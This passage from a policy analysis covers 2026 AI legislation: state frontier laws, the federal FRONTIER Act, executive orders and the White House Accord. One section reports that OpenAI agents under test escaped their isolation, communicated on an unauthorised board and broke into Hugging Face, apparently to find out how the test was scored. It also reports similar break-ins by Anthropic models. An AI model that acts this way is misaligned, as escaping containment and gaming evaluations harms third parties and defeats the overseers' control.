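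White House pressure may have caused the postponement, although the letter itself cannot have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which revealed the letter on 15 February, cites a source who said that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. They reportedly told him that no change would satisfy them. The letter could then have discouraged House leaders from reviving the bill in the remaining three weeks. They may also have had their own doubts. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns, and Governor Spencer Cox told PBS Utah's *What’s Next for Bills That Didn’t Pass the Legislature* that he broadly agreed with the federal government.

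The president has no legal say over state bills, but he leads the party that controls Utah's legislature. Republican legislators there had more to lose by defying him than Democrats in Illinois did. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois acted despite the administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also pressed lawmakers in other Republican states to change AI bills. In a joint letter quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a group of Republican state lawmakers objected to officials pressing legislators to abandon such bills.

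Fiefia's AI bill did not keep him from winning the Republican primary on 23 June, when he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a primary, so the result does not show that voters chose him for the bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost a congressional primary the same year. Fiefia plans to introduce his bill again in 2027, so the White House may have only delayed Utah's decision by a year.

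### Colorado's early law

Colorado enacted an AI law 37 days after its introduction, faster than any other legislature discussed so far except Congress in the banking panic. The law covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care, and required the companies that make or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It did not target frontier models and had no compute threshold, so a small firm selling tenant-screening software could have had more obligations under it than the developer of a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions.

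Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on 17 May 2024 with stated reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and mainly requires that people be told when software has influenced a decision and be able to correct errors or ask for human review. Colorado was the only state that President Trump named in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios.

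Colorado passed its law quickly, but the first duty under it was slow to take effect. Legislators voted before they had settled what companies would have to do, then argued about it for two years after the law passed. The European Union similarly postponed its duties on high-risk uses but kept those on frontier models. Rules on uses affect thousands of businesses in many trades, each of which can show legislators a particular difficulty. A frontier law affects a handful of companies, most of which published safety frameworks before any state required it.

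### Laboratories or a patchwork

At the December panel Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. One state tries a policy, and others adopt it if it works. States have adopted one another's AI laws, but without first seeing them work. Hochul accepted California's text before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois legislators voted less than five months afterwards. Evidence will come slowly because incident reports are confidential in all three states, and the first anonymised summaries are due from California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. The Illinois audits are closer to an experiment, since other states can read the published versions before deciding whether to require their own.

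The industry objects that companies have to follow many inconsistent rules at once. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would suffer most.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also reports a November 2025 estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting the states' AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or some 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. That part of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws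 hold back adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

Neither number is much evidence about frontier laws. The count covers AI bills on every subject, and SB 53, signed that September, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The worry about small businesses does not apply to the main duties in such laws, which cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Companies can also manage the differences between the enacted laws. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one safety framework can serve all three states. None of the three appears to forbid anything that another requires, which is the kind of conflict in Schruers's example of age checks.

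Lawyers still describe the result differently. Levi and colleagues call it an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. For now "national standard" fits better, because New York's governor and the Illinois legislature chose to stay close to California, but the next state doesn't have to. If a state brought back SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, it could in effect extend that ban to the whole country, and companies could argue more convincingly that this was unfair to voters in other states.

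Illinois can recognise a federal law that requires independent audits and incident reports at least as strict as its own. A developer that complies with that federal law will then count as complying with the Illinois act. This could give the industry a single national set of rules without a fight over preemption, if Congress passed a strict enough law. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

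## The United States Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over state AI laws by passing a national law. By early December 2026, it had voted down an attempt to stop states from legislating on AI but had not enacted a frontier AI law.

A federal bill has to satisfy more veto players than a California bill. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. Before any of those votes, a committee normally has to approve the bill, and the majority party's leaders have to schedule it for a vote.

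### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. Republican leaders used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes. But they could not keep their own party united behind the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

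Cruz voted with the majority because he had clearly lost by then, so the margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Almost no senator wanted to go on record for overriding state laws with nothing to replace them, but many might still have accepted replacing them with a federal standard.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection". The framework had no legal force, but it showed legislators what kind of bill the president was likely to sign.

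### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked on transparency rules for social media. Their draft offered developers relief from state rules in exchange for federal duties. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

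The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan defended this preemption in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without one was just a moratorium. She also argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to review whether the law was working.

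Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. The AFL-CIO union federation also objected to the preemption clause. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had led the House's earlier AI task force with Obernolte, and colleagues said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

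Three years is a long time to suspend state action if time horizons double every four months, because they would grow 512-fold in that time. Trahan's time limit would help only if a later Congress acted faster than this one. But if Congress did nothing by the deadline, the states would regain their powers, which would give companies a reason to support a new federal law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

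Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer, each of which also carries the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
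| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register, summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether the precautions are good enough |

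The spending test improves on California's revenue test, because a company that has raised billions from investors but sold little could train a dangerous model without reaching $500 million in yearly revenue.

Much of the rest of the bill comes from the states. Its yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including the rule that lets a developer forbid the auditor to take notes. The bill is stricter about what safety frameworks must contain. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements, so a company could not comply by writing a lax framework and following it. The verification organisations would also judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, which the Illinois auditors do not do.

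The bill defines "adequate" loosely. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A company that believes its model will help cure cancer could use that benefit to justify a great deal of risk, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. A rule that capped the risk would be harder to argue with, though legislators would have to set the limit.

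Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The federal government could sue, and so could state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports.

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the three state laws. Its definition includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt or killed. The bill does not define loss of control, but OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company would very probably qualify.

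The new under secretary may be the bill's weak point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, lists the many tasks the bill assigns to that office, from licensing verification organisations to reviewing every incident report. The bill creates the post only in its list of definitions and provides no money beyond a registration fee that covers the cost of registration. The under secretary would still have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. The office could raise the thresholds for who must comply but not lower them, so Congress would have to vote again if smaller models became dangerous.

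### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term refers to a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's frontier law, SB 53, gives officials no power to stop a release.

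The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the secretary would notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. Within ten days the developer could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after reviewing the facts again. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

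Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore shut down a company's main product for more than a month on weak evidence, which is a serious power to give an official whom the president can fire at will. The bill would limit this power somewhat by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days and to lift the order once the danger had passed. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe.

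The emergency power resembles the kind Wilkinson and colleagues recommended. It is also the only part of the bill that could keep pace with the technology, because once the statute passed, after years of delay, the secretary could act within a day.

### The preemption clause

Section 9 of the bill is narrower than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud and discrimination. But the bill dropped the three-year limit that Trahan had defended in June, so the preemption would be permanent.

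The word "new" is ambiguous. California's SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so a court might conclude that SB 53's obligations were not new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace them.

If they succeeded, the public would temporarily lose some protection. The preemption clause has no starting date, so it would apply from enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish the federal safety framework and hire an auditor. During that year no state could enforce its own framework rules. Only a few federal duties, such as publishing a report with each new model, would begin at once. The sponsors could fix this by delaying preemption until the remaining federal duties began.

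### Eight committees

The House could have sent the June draft to as many as eight committees if it had been filed as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, classroom teaching and worker training as well as frontier safety. Different committees have jurisdiction over each subject, so a single slow chairman could have held up the rest of the bill.

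The package was therefore split into separate bills. Saxena reports that eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but elsewhere in the same article describes the eleven as going to several committees. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House also referred it to the Science Committee. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, after which the bills might be recombined into one for a December vote.

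Splitting the package let the committees work at the same time, but it also let members vote for popular measures, such as research grants and teacher training, without deciding the harder question of what to do about frontier developers. Recombining the bills would restore the old bargain, in which members who care about training grants have to accept the safety rules too, but it would also give opponents of the safety rules a reason to block the grants.

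### The Hugging Face attack as a focusing event

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July.

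The attack was about as good a focusing event as supporters of regulation could expect without a disaster. It was sudden, involved a leading company, and matched a danger that researchers had been describing for years. Congress also had a proposal ready, because a draft of the FRONTIER Act had come out in June. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape when she and her colleagues introduced the bill three days after OpenAI's discovery (statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The attack cannot have produced the bill, but it gave the sponsors a good argument for introducing it that week.

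Members of both parties responded with more bills, many of which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar aim.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents.
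- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

Axios reported in September that Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on 13 September that lawmakers had to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Three days later, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). One of them, Sam Liccardo, said the next day that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor.

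The event produced attention and proposals within weeks, but no law in the following four and a half months. Kingdon's theory helps to explain this, since the political conditions were not right. The Speaker, rather than the 107 signatories, controlled the House calendar, members were about to campaign for re-election, and the White House preferred the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Public opinion was not the obstacle. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

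The attack also gave those who could block a bill little reason to act. Few voters use Hugging Face, and nobody is known to have been hurt, whereas in September 2008 members' own constituents were losing money.

It may even have made agreement harder. After July, many Democrats wanted more than the FRONTIER Act offered, as the Sanders bill and Trahan's own later revisions suggest, and it became harder to ask them to give up state laws in exchange. The coming election also gave Democrats a reason to wait for a better bargaining position, and we can't separate the two effects.

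### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The same Congress had shown that it could act quickly on AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not. The act is binding, but it regulates people who publish these images and the platforms that host them, not the companies that train frontier models.

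| Step | TAKE IT DOWN Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| First introduced | 18 June 2024 | 23 July 2026 |
| Reintroduced in a new Congress | 16 January 2025 | Not yet |
| Enactment | 19 May 2025 (123 days after reintroduction, 335 after first introduction) | None by 4 December 2026 (134 days) |
| First duty in force | 19 May 2025 for individuals, 19 May 2026 for platforms | None |

The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, and it was then added to a year-end spending package that collapsed. Bills not enacted by the end of a Congress expire, so the sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had to reintroduce it in January. The Senate then passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

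Cruz was also the main Senate supporter of the moratorium on state AI laws, so a general enthusiasm for regulation doesn't explain his support for the Take It Down Act. The harm was familiar, and the victims, many of them teenage girls, could tell Congress what had happened to them. Legislators did not have to predict what a future model might do. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and the federal act left those laws alone, so there was no fight over preemption. Meta, Google and Snap supported the bill because it imposed little burden on them, and Melania Trump campaigned for it, which made a veto very unlikely. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful images to avoid trouble, but they had few allies in Congress.

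The European Union also banned AI tools for making such images in about eleven months, much faster than it had written its rules for frontier models. Two very different legislatures acted quickly on this subject and slowly on frontier safety, which suggests that speed depends at least as much on the subject as on the institutions.

### Chip rules in the defence bill

In the autumn of 2026 Congress moved quickly on a subject closer to frontier AI, the sale of advanced chips to China. Rules on these sales bind chipmakers and would affect frontier developers only indirectly, by limiting what their Chinese rivals can train.

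On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the board. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times) reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to put three bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

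The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues had described the ban as permanent a few days earlier, and negotiators had not yet released the final text. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track where exported chips end up, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

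Only five weeks passed between the *Times* report and Scott's consent, but the bills were older. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The scandal weakened the bills' main opponent; a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure. Leaders of both parties now supported new limits. The defence bill also gave those limits a deadline and an almost certain vote, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

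The chip rules were still not law on 4 December, because both chambers had yet to pass the defence bill and the president had yet to sign it. Even so, the episode supports the idea that a focusing event works best when the text is ready, the leaders agree and the text can be attached to another bill. The FRONTIER Act had a text in July, but by November its two authors no longer agreed on what it should say.

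### Trahan's revision and the new Congress

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse. Members of the new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, her version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released a full text.

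Floor preemption addresses state lawmakers' main objection, but it takes away most of what the industry hoped to gain. It also leaves open who decides which law is more protective. For example, a state might require an audit every two years by an auditor the state chooses, while federal law requires a yearly audit by a firm the company picks. Reasonable people could disagree about which law is stricter, and companies and states might spend years in court over it.

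Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested a way around this at the December panel in Washington. Keith reports that Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally, leaving the courts to settle direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get something close to a single standard. But that standard would be demanding, and the White House has asked for a minimally burdensome one.

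Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. In the Senate, they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate and at least 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In the House, they are about 31 votes short of two-thirds. Trahan's revision brings the bill closer to what her party wants, but Democrats still need some Republican senators and either the president's signature or many more Republican votes. Obernolte's support therefore matters even though he will be in the minority.

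Some senators want to deal with the committee problem first. John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and Chris Van Hollen has suggested a panel of both chambers that would develop wider proposals while the existing committees handled urgent bills. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. They also have practical reasons to resist, since several have bills under way and a new panel would need time to hire staff and learn the subject. But a special Senate committee wrote the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act after studying nuclear physics for only about two months. In October, Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule out a select panel. Chuck Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen for the Senate Democratic leadership on 1 December, had not said whether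 he supported one.

Investigations will probably come sooner than laws. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and testimony from AI companies without the president's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promises to do so. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with members from both parties, also plans to help Congress understand incidents quickly, but its members cannot fine anyone or stop a release.

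A frontier AI bill introduced on the first day of the new Congress would become law in late August 2027 if Congress moved as fast as it did on the Dodd-Frank Act. If the sponsors kept the FRONTIER Act's timetable, large developers would not have to follow a federal safety framework until August 2028.

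## Executive orders and voluntary agreements in the United States

A president can act on frontier AI without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies, and it usually takes effect when the president signs it. But it can bind a company only if Congress has already given an agency power over that company, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A voluntary agreement doesn't need a statute because it doesn't give anyone legal power over the companies that sign it.

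Presidents Biden and Trump tried both executive orders and voluntary agreements between 2023 and 2026. Orders and agreements have no date of introduction, so the table measures the time to each one from the event that most plausibly prompted it. The events were the release of ChatGPT, the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, and Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in that July.

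| | Biden's order, 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | White House Accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to signature | 334 days | 163 days | About two months | 75 days |
| Legal authority | Defense Production Act, for the reporting duty | Agencies' existing powers | Agencies' existing powers | None |
| Whom it binds | Agencies, and developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Agencies | Agencies | Nobody |
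| Who can enforce it against a developer | Federal government | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, or possibly the Federal Trade Commission |
| How it can end | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | New order or court ruling | New order | Companies stop complying |

### Biden's reporting duty

Biden began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. In May 2023 he met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies signed commitments in July and eight more signed in September. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws. The commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis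 Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

Biden made some of these voluntary commitments legally binding three months after the first companies signed them. His Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, to report their training plans, their precautions against theft and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

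The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked the order within hours, 448 days after Biden signed it. The companies' promises survived because there was no legal act for Trump to revoke. But the companies had kept them unevenly, and public information suggests that the 16 that eventually signed had on average done only about half of what they promised.

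### An order against state laws

Trump's allies failed twice in 2025 to get federal preemption into legislation, so he tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order. Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. An order can't preempt a state law by itself. A court would have to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute.

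The order had achieved little legally by June 2026. Broadband Breakfast described the preemption effort as stalled in the courts, but its article cites no rulings, only threats and objections. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected when the Federal Communications Commission tried to preempt state AI laws. The legal status of the broadband money was still uncertain, and the article names no state that had lost any.

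States kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after it, and Illinois enacted its own law the following July. The administration seems to have had more success with political pressure, at least in Utah.

Trump also told the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. That instruction led to the March 2026 framework. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft as an answer to the White House's call. The order's clearest result was therefore a proposal that Congress still had to pass.

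### Voluntary review of new models

Anthropic described its Mythos model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity and at first let only selected organisations use it. The model alarmed banks and utilities and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review process, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). An early draft of the resulting order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

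Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Because trusted partners usually get a model before the public does, the government would see it earlier than news reports suggest when they describe the period as 30 days before public release, as they often do. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence.

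Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. His complaint is only partly fair, because Biden's order compelled developers to report and Trump's doesn't compel them to do anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. Trump's order also provided no new money.

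Officials finished the review framework by about the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The administration discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules stayed private. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could legislate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

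Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test. There seems to be much less reason for the government to hide who can take part and what happens after a bad result. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles thanked companies in June for cooperating with the order, but outsiders cannot check how much access the companies gave.

### The export letter

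The administration could still compel a developer to act. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the review order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The models were Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public only days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

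This decision was binding, because Anthropic had to obey it despite objecting. No legislature discussed so far has acted against a frontier developer nearly as quickly. But the government gave little public explanation. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that Anthropic thought officials were worried about a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The company called the flaws relatively simple and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

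At a congressional hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models first. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global reports. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter". He noted that Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, which made it harder to rule out a political motive. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether export rules covered the models at all.

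The department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the legal argument remained unsettled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Official approval is very close to licensing, which Trump's order that month had declined to authorise. But that disclaimer applied only to one section of the order and did not limit the department's powers under export law.

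### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Its text takes up a single page. Each company promises to do four things, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
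- Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- Have an independent outsider assess the monitoring.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The clause on hacking is clearly a response to that summer's break-ins. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and might treat a broken public promise as one. However, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy.

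The signed accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, administration officials met the companies and agreed on some deadlines. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date.

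In early December, the full system of auditors and board committees was still a plan, but some companies already had parts of it. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and METR had reviewed internal data at Anthropic.

### What presidents gain and lose

The executive can act quickly. Trump's order came two months after the announcement of Mythos, and if time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 40% in that time. The executive also has knowledge that a congressional committee would struggle to gather. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction among the federal government's advantages over any private company. And a president can gather nearly all the frontier developers in one meeting, as Paulson did with the banks.

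A president who acts by executive order still faces opposition. The companies had no formal veto over the June order, but the review period was cut by two-thirds after industry objected. In Congress, they would at least have had to make some of those objections at public hearings.

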